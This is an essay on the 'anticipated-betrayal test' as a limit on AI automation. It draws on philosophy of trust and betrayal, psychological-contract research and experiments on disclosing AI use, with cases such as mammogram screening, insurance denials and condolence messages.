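# Would the affected person feel betrayed? Anticipated betrayal as a limit on AI automation

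## The test and three ways to read it

Under the anticipated-betrayal test, a deployer should not hand a task to artificial intelligence (AI) if the affected party would feel betrayed on learning of it. The deployer is the person or organisation that decides whether to automate the task. The affected party is the person who receives the result of the task or is subject to it, such as a patient, a customer or a grieving friend.

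Much practical advice about automation is to use a system if it does the job as well as a person and costs less, and to wait if it makes too many mistakes. Advice based on ability rules out less as AI improves. It also doesn't help someone who knows that a chatbot would write a better letter of condolence than she would, but still thinks she ought to write it herself. The anticipated-betrayal test is meant to capture her reason. The test is easy enough to apply to a letter between friends, but it is much less clear whether it can also serve as a principled limit on automation that binds a hospital or an insurer.

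### The parts of the test

Anyone who applies the test has to decide who the deployer is, who is affected, what the task is, what the affected person might discover and how they would probably react.

Whether AI automates a task or only assists with it can depend on how the task is described. Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, describes a trial with 700,000 women at 30 British screening sites to test whether software can replace the second human reader of a mammogram. If the task is "the second reading", the trial automates it fully, because no person does that work. If the task is "screening a woman for cancer", AI only assists, because a person still reads the images too. A woman might feel betrayed under one description and not the other, even though the clinic does the same thing in both cases. Friis and Riley's survey of Americans about AI in various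 jobs included a question on betrayal and treated assistance and full automation separately. The basic test concerns full automation, but a deployer can also apply it to assistance and should usually expect a milder reaction.

In most cases, the affected person never finds out that AI was used. Recipients of AI-written messages rarely suspect AI, yet judge the sender harshly once they know, according to a University of Michigan account of research by Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar. A deployer could therefore often count on going undetected, so the test requires the deployer to suppose that the affected person does find out, however unlikely this is. The imagined discovery should also be accurate. If the sender wrote a letter and a program corrected the spelling, a friend who heard that "AI wrote this" would be reacting to something that did not happen.

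Philosophers dispute what betrayal is, but it is narrower than anger or disappointment. People who lose money are angry whoever made the decision. A rough way to isolate the reaction relevant to the test is to compare how the person would react to learning that AI did the task with how she would react if a human had done it with the same result, and count only the difference.

Finally, the test can only rule out automating a task. A task that would leave nobody feeling betrayed may still be a bad one to automate, for example because the AI makes errors or because people would lose a skill they need.

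### Four cases

*A condolence message.* A man sends a bereaved friend an AI-written message of sympathy. In a well-known similar case from February 2023, two administrators at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College signed an email to the campus about a mass shooting at Michigan State University. HuffPost reported that small print at the bottom described the text as a paraphrase from ChatGPT. The college soon apologised and admitted that using the chatbot had been "poor judgment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023).

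In one case, an AI system decides that an insurer will not pay for a treatment. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, reviews an article by the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva, who cites a survey in which 84% of health insurers used AI or machine learning, most of them to review whether to cover care. Monahan also recalls that decades ago patients were furious with the human "bean counters" who overruled their doctors. So a good deal of the anger in this case has nothing to do with AI, and the case has to be compared with one in which a human makes the decision.

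A patient who has a medical scan may never meet the person who reads it, and above all she wants the reading to be right.

*Tidied meeting notes.* In an example from *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it* (Sahebi and Montefiore, 2026), you use AI to clean up your notes from a meeting, a colleague remarks on how clear they are, and you say nothing. Sahebi and Montefiore think this deceives the colleague a little but is arguably permissible. They find it harder to excuse an AI-written eulogy that someone delivers for an old friend. The notes are a useful easy case because a test that forbade them would be far too strict.

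### Prediction, warrant and reflection

The words "would feel betrayed" can mean at least three things. In the *prediction version*, the deployer predicts what the affected party would actually feel. In the *warrant version*, the deployer asks whether feeling betrayed would be justified. In the *reflective version*, the deployer asks what the affected party would feel if they were informed and had reflected.

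Suppose a clinic hands the second reading of its mammograms to AI. One patient believes that computers miss cancers and would feel betrayed if she learned of the change. The clinic never told her that two people would read her images, and assume that it owes her a competent reading and nothing more specific. The prediction version forbids the change, at least for her, because she would feel betrayed, while the warrant version permits it because the clinic has broken no commitment.

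For the reflective version, the clinic has to imagine how she would react if she had better information. For instance, she might learn of a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, discussed in *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026), in which screening with AI as the first reader found 29% more cancers without more false alarms. If this changes her mind, the reflective version permits what the prediction version forbids.

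So far the warrant and reflective versions agree, but they can differ if the clinic's invitation letter promised that two radiologists would read every image. The warrant version then forbids the change, because the patient would be justified in feeling betrayed. The reflective version might allow it, because once she knows the evidence she may prefer the AI and not care about the letter, even though the clinic would still have broken its promise.

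Deployers can check a prediction by asking people or watching what they do, but the feeling they correctly predict may rest on the affected party's ignorance or prejudice. The reflective version filters out ignorance. However, it requires a forecast about a hypothetical person whom nobody can observe, and someone has to decide what counts as being informed. The warrant version comes closest to what most people mean by a moral limit, but deployers must already know what they owe the affected party to apply it. If they do know, imagining how that party would feel may add nothing.

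The test also faces a problem when the affected person never finds out. If the bereaved friend never learns who wrote the message, he never feels betrayed, so why should a hypothetical feeling count against sending it? The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued that secrecy can sometimes make right an action that would be wrong if done openly, and a deployer could use that argument to defend sending the message. The argument is hard to answer on the prediction version of the test. A defender of the warrant version can reply that the feeling matters as a sign of a wrong, which exists whether or not anyone finds out.

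### Tests of this kind in use

People already reason this way, though seldom so explicitly. *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, begins with a "confession box" that the artist Olivia Tai set up in a San Francisco park. Passers-by confessed to having AI write a breakup text or a birthday letter to a girlfriend's grandmother. Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB, who worked with Tai, gives the example of using AI to write your wedding vows. Her rule is that you shouldn't do it if you would not be comfortable telling your partner.

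Newman's rule depends on the deployer's discomfort rather than the partner's reaction, and the two can differ because people are embarrassed about plenty of harmless things. Still, the same report gives some reason to take the discomfort seriously. In experiments with imagined scenarios, Danielle Hass, who studies consumer behaviour, found that people felt guilty about using AI for personal messages whether or not they had used AI before. She attributes the guilt to a sense of dishonesty. Tai and the researcher Scott Claessens mention exceptions, such as couples without a shared native language and people with dyslexia.

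Similar rules circulate in everyday advice. ExpertClick's *One question to ask before using AI in writing* tells writers to consider how readers would feel if they knew exactly how AI had contributed. AI for Beginners' *Should I tell people I used AI?* contains nearly the same question, whether the other person would feel deceived. If the answer is yes, it advises telling the person, whereas the anticipated-betrayal test rules out automating the task at all. These two pages don't show how many people think this way.

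The AI developer Anthropic also uses the idea. Its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company's AI model should behave, treats it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude expects a person to be upset on learning how it was influencing them. This applies to influence on someone's beliefs and choices, not to the automation of a task. A warning sign is also weaker than a prohibition, because it is a reason to stop and look again.

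The best evidence on how people draw such lines at work comes from *Drawing the Line* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2025), an interview study of where 22 academics and communications professionals do and do not use generative AI, and why. The participants relied on rules of thumb about types of task rather than weighing each use afresh, and they had both practical and ethical reasons for these rules. In *Morally Repugnant AI?* (2026), a set of seminar slides by the same researchers, the rules have the form "A but not B". An academic would use AI to get the key points for a lecture but not to write a whole lecture. A marketer would use it to make infographics but not pictures of products for sale, because trust matters in a transaction. Another marketer would use it to extend an existing promotional image but not to generate an entire show poster.

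Several of these lines separate assisting a person from replacing one, but only some of them have much to do with betrayal. The marketer who would not generate product pictures is thinking of the buyer, who is clearly an affected party. The academic's reason was that a lecture written by AI "wouldn't be my contribution", and the poster-maker spoke of the integrity of art. Neither reason depends on how an audience would feel. The anticipated-betrayal test thus matches one kind of reason that Downes and colleagues heard, and a sample of 22 participants from two fields can't show how common that kind is elsewhere.

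### Rules that look elsewhere

Other rules for deciding whether to use AI leave out the affected person's reaction or consider it only indirectly. Two come from Bruce Schneier, who writes on security and teaches public policy at Harvard. *Where AI Provides Value*, his 2025 essay with Nathan Sanders, recommends looking for a bottleneck in speed, scale, scope (the range of things one system can do) or sophistication (the number of factors it can take into account). AI makes less sense where none of these holds a task back. An insurer with a million claims is limited by speed and scale, so the rule favours AI, whatever the claimants think. Schneier and Sanders also complain that AI suggestions in text messages sacrifice "the sincerity of human communication", but this objection doesn't follow from their rule, because sincerity is not one of its four dimensions.

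In *Should You Use AI for a Task?*, Schneier credits the other rule to an AI researcher. It is based on an analogy with a forklift, which is fine for moving heavy things at work but pointless for lifting weights at the gym. Under this rule, AI is suitable when a task has to be done and no one cares how, but probably unsuitable when how it is done matters at least as much. Schneier's main example is a student who has AI write an essay and so, as the user, loses the benefit of the exercise. With the condolence message, the writer may need no practice, and the person who cares how it was written is the recipient. "No one cares how" could cover the recipient too, but then the rule needs an account of whose caring counts, which is much the same problem that the anticipated-betrayal test has.

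The publicity test is an older and closer parallel. Immanuel Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, could not be made public. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein adopt a version that bars governments from choosing any policy they would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to their citizens. Kant's test, too, can only forbid actions. It is also ambiguous in a way that parallels the difference between the prediction and reflective versions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that Kant had an ideal, rational public in mind, while a real public's verdict would depend on which public one happened to face.

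Yet people can feel betrayed even by something done openly. Peabody College disclosed its use of ChatGPT in the email itself and still had to apologise. Openness is an even weaker safeguard against betrayal when the organisation is powerful. Some of Kant's own examples depend on whether announcing a plan would defeat it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that on this reading a sufficiently strong despot can announce almost anything. An insurer whose customers cannot easily leave has a milder form of that power. It could announce that AI refuses claims and lose very little, even if its customers felt betrayed.

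The golden rule is to treat others as you would have them treat you or, in its negative form, to do nothing to them that you would not have done to you. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* mentions a question parents use to teach it, "How would you feel if?" The anticipated-betrayal test differs because it concerns the feelings of the person affected, not those of the person acting. An insurance executive who would be happy to have AI decide her own claims could automate her customers' claims without breaking the golden rule, even though her customers might object. Philosophy Now's *The Golden Rule Revisited* describes an inverted rule, to treat others as *they* would have you treat them. This rule considers the right person but is too demanding, since every claimant would like to be paid. The anticipated-betrayal test is narrower, because someone can be refused what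 he wants without being betrayed.

### What a principled limit must do

Many real feelings about AI make poor rules, so the anticipated-betrayal test must meet three conditions to be a principled limit and not just a useful prompt to the conscience.

The test must give reasons that the deployer and the affected person could both examine. "She would be upset" describes a state of mind without explaining what there is to be upset about. Hooker's *Publicity in morality* (2010) defends a related requirement, that moral rules be suitable for public acknowledgement and so for justifying one's behaviour to others. If an insurer told a claimant "we kept a human reviewer because our research predicted you would mind", it would have explained its conduct but hardly justified it.

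The test must treat like cases alike. *Golden rule reasoning, moral judgment, and law* draws from the philosopher R. M. Hare the principle that we should never tolerate double standards where cases are relevantly similar. Two women might have the same scan at the same clinic, but only one would feel betrayed if an AI read it. Either the difference between their feelings is relevant and the clinic may owe them different things, or the test has produced a double standard. This problem is clearly most serious for the prediction version of the test.

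The test's result must not depend on what suits the deployer, who both makes the forecast and gains from a favourable one. An insurer that would save money by automating refusals will easily believe that claimants do not mind who refuses them. The golden rule helps somewhat, because it checks whether deployers are making an unjustified exception of themselves, but a sincere deployer can still guess in his own favour. Self-interest can also push against automation. Blackstone writes of two radiologists who want AI to take over their paperwork and leave the reading of images to people, and who have founded a company to ease the load on their profession. They may be right about what patients want, but their stake in the answer is a reason to ask the patients.

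## What betrayal is and when the feeling is warranted

An affected person who objects to automation needs to point to something in the deployer's conduct as well as to her own distress. Whether feeling betrayed is evidence of such conduct depends on what betrayal is. Most philosophers who have written about betrayal start from trust, because anyone can injure or disappoint us, but we tend to speak of betrayal only where there was trust to abuse.

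### Trust, reliance and commitment

Much of the modern discussion goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which distinguishes trust from mere reliance. For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who told the time by his regular habits, were relying only on those habits. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, still less betrayed them. People often trust someone and merely rely on them at the same time. A shopper may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves and also trust him not to want his customers harmed.

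Baier also treated trust as a relation with three parts, in which one person trusts another *with* something she cares about. The trusted person has limited discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly he meant it. We give surgeons and plumbers a good deal of discretion and trust them to use it competently and without malice, which for Baier includes not misleading us about how they used it. Many disputes about automation are about how far this discretion extends. A radiologist can presumably choose her own software, as a plumber chooses his tools, but whether she can leave the whole reading to the software depends on what the patient entrusted to her.

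Richard Holton's *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994) distinguishes trust from reliance by the attitude of the person who trusts. To trust someone to do something is to rely on them to do it and to be ready to feel betrayed if they don't. A driver may be angry when her car breaks down, but she isn't normally ready to feel betrayed by it. Holton gives the example of a drama class in which you close your eyes and let yourself fall, leaving the others to catch you. You can decide to trust them without first concluding that they will. His account ties trust to the feeling that the anticipated-betrayal test uses, but it doesn't explain when that feeling is justified, since a person can be ready to feel betrayed by someone who owes her nothing.

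Katherine Hawley's 2014 journal article supplies such a condition. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, a critical discussion of her work, quotes her definitions. You trust someone to do something if you think they are committed to doing it and you rely on them to follow through. You distrust them if you think they are committed but don't rely on them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of someone who reliably brings too much lunch to work. A colleague might plan on eating the leftovers, but the owner does nothing wrong if he finishes the lunch himself one day, because he never committed to sharing it.

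In Hawley's more dramatic example, two armed strangers meet in a desert in the Wild West, where everybody knows there are no rules. One may confidently predict that the other will let him live. If the other shoots him, the shooter shows many vices but not untrustworthiness, because nobody there has promised, even implicitly, not to kill or injure anyone.

Hawley understood commitments very broadly. They can be implicit or explicit, trivial or weighty, and a person can acquire one by taking on a role. You can also trust someone to keep a commitment they made to somebody else. If your daughter's friend promises her a lift home from a party, and you drink several glasses of wine because you won't need to drive, you are trusting the friend to keep that promise. In the same way, a patient might rely on a commitment that a laboratory made to her doctor.

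Avishai Margalit's *On Betrayal* (2017) is much more restrictive. As Michael Walzer explains in a review for The New York Review of Books, Margalit distinguishes thick relations, which hold between family, friends, fellow believers and fellow citizens, from thin relations with strangers, with whom we share only our humanity. Betrayal is the breaking of a thick relation. It comes as an "epistemic shock" because the betrayed person discovers that she was not special to the other, or that someone has taken her place. People can leave a relation without betraying anyone, for example by ending a friendship or emigrating, but not when the friend is ill or the country is in danger.

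The AI-written condolence message fits this account well. The bereaved friend would learn how little attention he had received when he needed it. But an insurer and a claimant have only a thin relation. If Margalit is right, the insurer can cheat the claimant but can't betray her, and the test hardly applies outside private life. Walzer thinks that people can be betrayed in thin relations too. His example is the Munich Agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia, a country that the British prime minister described as far away and unknown. Clement Attlee said that its people had been betrayed, and Walzer thinks he was right. France had a treaty of alliance with Czechoslovakia, so Hawley's idea of commitment explains at least part of what Attlee had in mind. Her idea also applies to insurers, which make many promises to strangers.

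### Predictive and normative expectations

Kant's neighbours had a *predictive expectation*, a belief about what someone will do. A *normative expectation* is a belief about what someone owes you. You can have either without the other. If a friend is always late, you predict he will be late again and still think he owes it to you to be on time.

It isn't obvious what patients mean when they say they "expect" a doctor to read their scans. They may mean only that doctors always have, in which case the use of AI would surprise them. If they mean that the clinic owes them a doctor, then using AI may wrong them, provided they are right about what the clinic owes.

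Disappointment requires only a failed prediction or hope, but feeling betrayed involves an expectation about how someone ought to act, which is why we can ask whether the feeling is justified.

Betrayal also differs from deception and unfairness. A poker player who bluffs deceives the other players without betraying them, because they all agreed to a game that allows bluffing. A man who promised to look after his sick brother, and then tells him he has changed his mind, betrays him without deceiving him. Someone who jumps a queue is unfair to strangers who never trusted him with anything, while an insurer that betrays its customers by breaking the same promise to each of them may still treat them all alike. These wrongs often occur together, and an angry patient is unlikely to distinguish them. If a clinic promises a patient that two radiologists will read her scan, and secretly uses one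 radiologist and a program, it both deceives her and breaks its promise. If it told her on the day of the scan, it would no longer be deceiving her, but it would still be breaking its promise.

### How an unmet expectation becomes a feeling of betrayal

The psychology of betrayal is most developed for employment. *When Employees Feel Betrayed*, a 1997 article by Elizabeth Morrison and Sandra Robinson, concerns the *psychological contract*, an employee's beliefs about what she and her employer owe each other. These beliefs usually go well beyond the written contract. Morrison and Robinson distinguished *breach*, the employee's judgment that the organisation has not met its obligations, from *violation*, the anger and sense of betrayal that may follow.

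In Morrison and Robinson's model, the process begins in one of two ways. The organisation may renege, meaning it recognises an obligation but is unable or unwilling to meet it. Or the two sides may have understood the obligation differently from the start (incongruence). The employee then has to notice the discrepancy. She is more likely to do so if the promise was vivid to her and if she is watching for one, as people do when they feel uncertain or already distrust the organisation.

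Next she compares what each side has done with what each side promised. Roughly, she perceives a breach if

benefits received ÷ benefits promised < contributions made ÷ contributions promised.

An employee who believes she has done everything she promised, but has received only two thirds of what the organisation promised her, will therefore perceive a breach. A colleague who knows he has done only half of his part may not see the same shortfall as a breach. People differ in how large the gap must be before they perceive one.

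Whether the employee then feels betrayed by the perceived breach depends on how she interprets it. She considers how much she has lost, why it happened, how fairly the organisation treated her, and what norms she thinks govern the relationship. The feeling is strongest if she concludes that the organisation could have kept its promise and chose not to. It is weaker if the organisation had no choice or if there was an honest misunderstanding.

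Suppose a translation agency replaces a translator with AI. Years ago a manager told her that good people would always have work there. He may have meant "as long as clients want human translators", which would make this a case of incongruence. Rumours about automation have made her watchful, and she has given up many weekends for the agency, so her contributions look large in the comparison. If the agency is close to bankruptcy, she may be more sad than bitter. If it is profitable and spent the past year having her correct the AI's drafts without telling her what the corrections were for, she will probably feel betrayed.

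Suppose an author paid the same agency to translate her novel. The agency's brochure referred to "our translators", and she pictured people, while the agency thought it was selling a translation. She has paid in full, so any shortfall will look like a breach to her, but if the AI's translation is good she may never notice one. Morrison and Robinson wrote about employees, and a client who buys one translation has fewer dealings with the agency to build a sense of mutual obligation. The steps still help explain why the translator and the author might react differently to the same decision.

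This model can help deployers predict a reaction, but it describes perceptions, which can be wrong at every step. The translator may misremember what the manager said or overestimate her contribution. A deployer could also use the model cynically, by keeping its promises vague and blaming the market for everything. Fewer people would then feel betrayed, although the deployer would be treating them no better.

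### An argument for the test

The philosophical accounts suggest the following argument for treating anticipated betrayal as a limit on automation.

1. Betrayal is the breach of a commitment on which someone was entitled to rely.
2. A warranted feeling of betrayal marks such a breach.
3. Some tasks carry a commitment that a person will do them.
4. Automating those tasks therefore wrongs the affected party.

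This argument supports only the warrant version of the test, because it provides no reason to count a feeling of betrayal that the deployer can predict but nobody can justify.

The definition of betrayal in (1) looks too broad in some cases and too narrow in others. A courier who delivers a sofa a day late has breached a commitment, but calling him a traitor would be absurd. Someone who secretly enjoys his friend's failures has broken no obvious commitment, yet he lacks the good will that Baier thought essential to trust. The courier case is easier to answer. A defender of the argument can require that the commitment protect something important, or can stop calling minor cases "betrayal", because the customer has a complaint against the courier either way.

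The defender can account for the false friend by saying that friendship brings unspoken commitments. Hawley allowed for these, and Lewendon-Evans's review of her later book, *How To Be Trustworthy*, describes commitment as central to her account of both trust and betrayal. But if we assume an unspoken commitment every time someone feels betrayed, the definition can never turn out to be wrong, and a deployer can't use it to decide anything. There has to be evidence of the commitment apart from the feeling, such as what the deployer said, what its role involves or what it encouraged people to count on.

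A critic may object that (2) adds nothing, because a deployer who has already established the breach doesn't need to imagine the feeling. This is the most damaging objection to the test as a moral principle, but the test is still useful.

Baier observed that people notice trust much as they notice air, when it becomes scarce or polluted. A hospital manager who lists the hospital's commitments will probably think of the written ones. Imagining a patient who has just found out about the automation may bring the unwritten ones to mind. The manager then has to look for a commitment behind the imagined reaction, and drop the objection if there is no such commitment. In this way the test helps deployers find reasons against automating, but the reasons come from the commitments.

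The claim in (3), that some tasks carry a commitment that a person will do them, faces a historical objection. Until recently only people could read a scan or write a letter, so nobody had reason to promise that a person would. Patients took it for granted, as Kant's neighbours took his habits for granted. A defender can reply that commitments often cover situations nobody foresaw. In Baier's example, a parent sends a child to post an important letter. If the mailbox is sealed, the parent trusts him to do something sensible, like bringing the letter home, and not to leave it on the ledge. What is sensible depends on why the letter matters. Similarly, if the point of reading a scan is to get the right answer, a clinic that uses accurate software may be keeping its commitment. But the point of a condolence message is largely that a friend gave you some time and thought, which software can't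 do for him.

Commitments can also come with a job. *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) argues that when we judge whether to trust officials, we mainly consider what commitments they have and whether they fulfil them, and only secondarily whether they want to serve our interests. A benefits officer might therefore owe claimants her own judgment even if she never promised it. But a job description can just as easily commit her to correct and prompt decisions without specifying how she makes them.

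"A person will do them" can mean a particular person or any qualified person. The friend who sends condolences owes his own words, so he would also let the bereaved man down by paying a secretary to write them. The clinic that promised two radiologists owes the work of any two qualified people, so only its commitment is specifically about humans. This distinction matters when we try to isolate the reaction to AI. If we compare the AI-written message with one by a hired secretary, AI may seem to make no difference, because both let the bereaved man down. The right comparison is with a message that the friend wrote himself.

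The conclusion in (4) follows only if we also assume that breaking a commitment wrongs the person it is owed to. It usually does, but the affected person can release the deployer from the commitment, as when a patient agrees to let AI read her scan. A clinic can also change its invitation letter before the next round of screening, which is closer to what Margalit calls leaving than to breaking. Some trust also does not deserve protection. Baier thought that betraying someone's trust could even be praiseworthy under tyranny or injustice.

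The case is harder when keeping the promise would do serious damage. If AI would find cancers that the second radiologist would miss, the clinic may be right to break its word. A defender of the test can accept this and say that the patient still has a complaint, and that the clinic owes her an explanation and perhaps an apology. That seems correct, but it weakens the test from a prohibition on automating to a strong reason against it.

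### Three hard cases

*Undiscovered betrayal.* The bereaved friend never learns that AI wrote the message he received. Thomas Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argued that a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back suffers a misfortune even if he never feels the effects. Nagel thought that some things are good or bad for a person because of his relation to other people and events, whether or not he experiences them. On this view, breaking a deathbed promise injures the dead man.

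Nagel later explained why discovering a betrayal hurts, in a passage Fischer (2009) quotes in *Our Stories*. According to Nagel, the natural view is that the discovery makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed. He argues that the opposite view, that betrayal is bad because discovering it makes us unhappy, leaves the unhappiness without a reasonable basis. Fischer uses this argument against the suggestion that the mere possibility of unpleasant experiences explains why betrayal is bad. The prediction version of the test is similar to that suggestion, because it treats what the friend would feel as the reason not to send the message.

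A hedonist, who thinks that only experiences can be good or bad for someone, can reply that people learn to hate betrayal because it so often leads to pain, and that they go on hating it in the rare case where it doesn't. Nagel's account better explains what would upset the friend, which is that someone treated his grief as a chore. But it doesn't identify which acts are betrayals, and it gives the friend no reason to mind if automating the message was harmless.

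Baier instead proposed that a trust relationship is morally bad to the extent that either party relies on something in the other, such as fear or ignorance, that would weaken if the other knew it was being relied on. The sender of the AI-written message relies on his friend's ignorance, so he fails this test whether or not the friend ever finds out. Baier allowed exceptions. Citizens can trust intelligence officers, for example, while accepting that the officers will keep some things from them.

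A person can feel betrayed without cause. Suppose the same woman has read the announcements at a railway station for twenty years. The railway company replaces her with a synthetic voice, and a commuter who had grown fond of her feels betrayed. He expected to keep hearing her, but the company never committed to keeping her on for his sake. Baier suggested that trust is proper only if the trusted party had some chance to accept or refuse it. The company had no such chance, because it didn't know the commuter was counting on it. Telling passengers in advance would be kind, and the announcer may have a grievance of her own, but the company has not wronged the commuter. His case would be stronger if the company had spent those years advertising that she would always be there.

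An insurance policy states that a doctor will review every refusal, but a program turns down a claim and no doctor looks at it. When the claimant finds out, she doesn't feel betrayed, because she never believed the policy. Under the prediction version of the test, the insurer therefore did nothing wrong. Yet it broke its promise to her, just as it would have if she had been more trusting.

This claimant fits Hawley's definition of distrust, since she believes that the insurer has a commitment but doesn't rely on the insurer to meet it. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* qualifies this definition with the example of Hillary, who knows that an online retailer will keep its promise to deliver by Christmas but buys from a local shop because she wants to support it. She doesn't rely on the retailer, but she doesn't distrust it either. Distrust requires that a person hold back because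 of doubts about the other party, as the claimant does. In both cases the commitment exists whether or not anyone relies on it.

It is less clear that the insurer *betrays* the claimant. On Holton's account she never trusted it, because she was never ready to feel betrayed. Under (1), it is enough that she was entitled to rely on the promise. Whether or not we call it betrayal, in applying the test we have to consider how someone who had taken the insurer at its word could justifiably feel. Otherwise an insurer could escape the test by getting a bad enough reputation, or because some people have learned to expect little. Baier noted that people in unjust systems often have to act as if they trusted those with power over them, and the claimant, too, has nowhere else to send her claim.

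### Who does the betraying

People do not seem inclined to accuse the AI itself of disloyalty. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 non-experts and showed them invented conversations in which an AI behaved badly. In the conversation meant to illustrate betrayal, the AI revealed that it was using a person's entire chat history to improve its own performance and profitability. Fifteen participants had mixed feelings, six thought the behaviour was good and six thought it was bad. By comparison, 25 condemned an AI that gave absurd advice on structuring a paper. No participant discussed the betrayal scenario in terms of loyalty. They talked about consent, and some thought the user should have known better.

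The interviews suggest that people focus on whoever is responsible for an AI program rather than on the program itself. Earlier in the interviews, 17 participants brought up harmful human uses of AI, and one remarked that "the worst parts of ChatGPT are the humans behind it". But in this scenario nobody handed a person's task to AI, so the interviews don't show how patients would feel about a clinic that did.

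Hawley's account gives a reason to look there. We rely on a shelf to hold books, but the shelf has made no commitment to hold them. A chatbot is a harder case because it can produce the words "I promise". If it can't take on obligations, someone else is still bound by the promise, most likely the deployer who had it talk to customers. The developer is less likely to be bound, unless it made its own assurances to the affected party.

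Many deployers are organisations, and philosophers disagree about whether we can trust an organisation or only rely on it. Baier included firms and nations among those we trust. Hawley was sceptical, mainly because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance does not carry over to groups. *Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023) takes up this doubt. It may be strange to count on an insurance company's good will, but companies make promises and sign contracts, and courts hold them to both, which is all the argument for the test requires.

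The deployer and the maker of the promise can be different parties. Suppose a hospital promises that doctors will answer patients' messages, and one doctor quietly leaves hers to a chatbot. She is the deployer because she made the decision, and she has exceeded what the hospital and her patients entrusted to her. The hospital has also broken its promise, perhaps through no fault of its own. If the hospital had instead ordered its doctors to use the chatbot, patients might still feel betrayed by the doctor whose name appears under the message. Their feeling would be warranted, but the blame would belong to the hospital, which made the decision.

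## Hidden use of AI versus any use of AI

A patient who finds out that a chatbot wrote the reply under her doctor's name can object both that he let her believe he had answered her and that he didn't answer her himself. The first objection is to *concealment*, which means letting the affected party believe that a human did what AI did. The second is to *substitution*, which means having AI do what a human did before, whether or not anyone knows about it.

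If people feel betrayed only when AI use is hidden, a deployer who expects them to feel betrayed can tell them about the AI and keep using it. The anticipated-betrayal test would then identify where to disclose AI use, but it wouldn't limit automation. It gives a reason to keep a human only if people also feel betrayed when they know an AI has replaced a person.

The wording of the test makes it hard to tell whether someone objects to hidden use of AI or to any use of it. The deployer imagines the affected person discovering the AI, and people can only discover what they did not already know, so the thought experiment includes some concealment. One way to remove the concealment is to imagine telling the patient in advance. If she would mind just as much after reading "a chatbot answers messages here", her complaint is about a chatbot replacing a person.

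### The insurer experiment

*AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to separating reactions to hidden AI use from reactions to any AI use. In it, 401 people in the United States imagined shopping for health insurance and coming across a fictitious company, PWXL. Some read that PWXL claimed to use AI in providing its services, and others that it claimed not to. In every version, the customer falls ill a few months later, and PWXL covers less of the cost than she expected. She then learns whether the company used AI to calculate her coverage. Combining the two claims with the two facts gives four versions, each with about 100 participants.

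Participants rated their sense of betrayal on a 7-point scale. They also reported their attitude to the company and how likely they would be to renew.

| What the insurer did | Betrayal | Attitude | Likelihood of renewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied using AI, but used it | 5.51 | 2.12 | 1.95 |
| Claimed to use AI, but did not | 5.20 | 2.44 | 2.22 |
| Admitted using AI, and used it | 5.06 | 2.49 | 2.04 |
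| Said it used no AI, and used none | 4.37 | 3.39 | 3.06 |

Even the honest insurer that used no AI scored above the midpoint of 4, so much of the ill feeling was about the money. The insurer that admitted using AI scored 0.69 points higher than that insurer, and the one that secretly used AI scored 1.14 points higher. Denying the use of AI therefore added 0.45 points, which suggests that replacing people with AI did more of the damage than hiding it.

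Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla did not test either of those steps. They planned only two comparisons. Denied use produced significantly more betrayal than honest non-use, and the effect was large. A false claim to use AI did not differ significantly from admitted use. From the standard deviations they report, the 0.69 gap is about three and a half times its standard error (roughly, the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce), and the 0.45 gap is about two and a half times. Neither gap looks like the result of chance, but both calculations were made after the results were known.

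The false claim also complicates the sum. That insurer's customers had no AI deciding anything, yet they felt more betrayed than the honest insurer's customers by 0.83 points, so a lie can do harm with no substitution at all. To use all four scores, suppose that using AI, lying about it and advertising it each add a fixed amount to the feeling of betrayal. Then

use + advertising = 0.69
lie + advertising = 0.83
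use + lie = 1.14

which gives 0.50 for using AI, 0.64 for the lie and 0.19 for the advertising. Now the lie matters slightly more. The calculation assumes that a false boast about AI is as bad as a false denial, which is doubtful, so the exact split means little. But on either calculation a substantial part is left for the use of AI itself.

The betrayal scale probably exaggerates the effect of lying. Only one of its five statements is "I felt betrayed". The others are about feeling cheated, feeling lied to, and believing that the company intended to take advantage of the customer or tried to abuse her. Anyone whose insurer has lied will agree that she felt lied to, even if she doesn't feel betrayed.

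On the other hand, some of the 0.69 could be a reaction to vague disclosure. The insurer that admitted using AI had said only that it used AI in its services. A customer who took this to mean a chatbot on the website might feel misled when she learned that AI had set her payment.

The answers about renewing are harder to explain that way. Customers were only slightly more willing to renew with the insurer that admitted using AI (2.04) than with the one that denied it (1.95), but far more willing to renew with the one that used none (3.06).

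The denial in this experiment was an outright lie, but most concealment is silence, which no version tested. The customer also never got the payment she expected in any version. People might react much less strongly when AI reads a scan correctly, whether or not the clinic mentions the AI.

### What people lose by disclosing

Researchers have done more experiments on trust than on betrayal. Schilke and Reimann (2025) summarise 13 of their own, with more than 5,000 participants, in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*. In each, people had less trust in someone who disclosed using AI than in someone who did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives the size of some of these drops. Students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor used AI for grading, investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed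 AI, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%.

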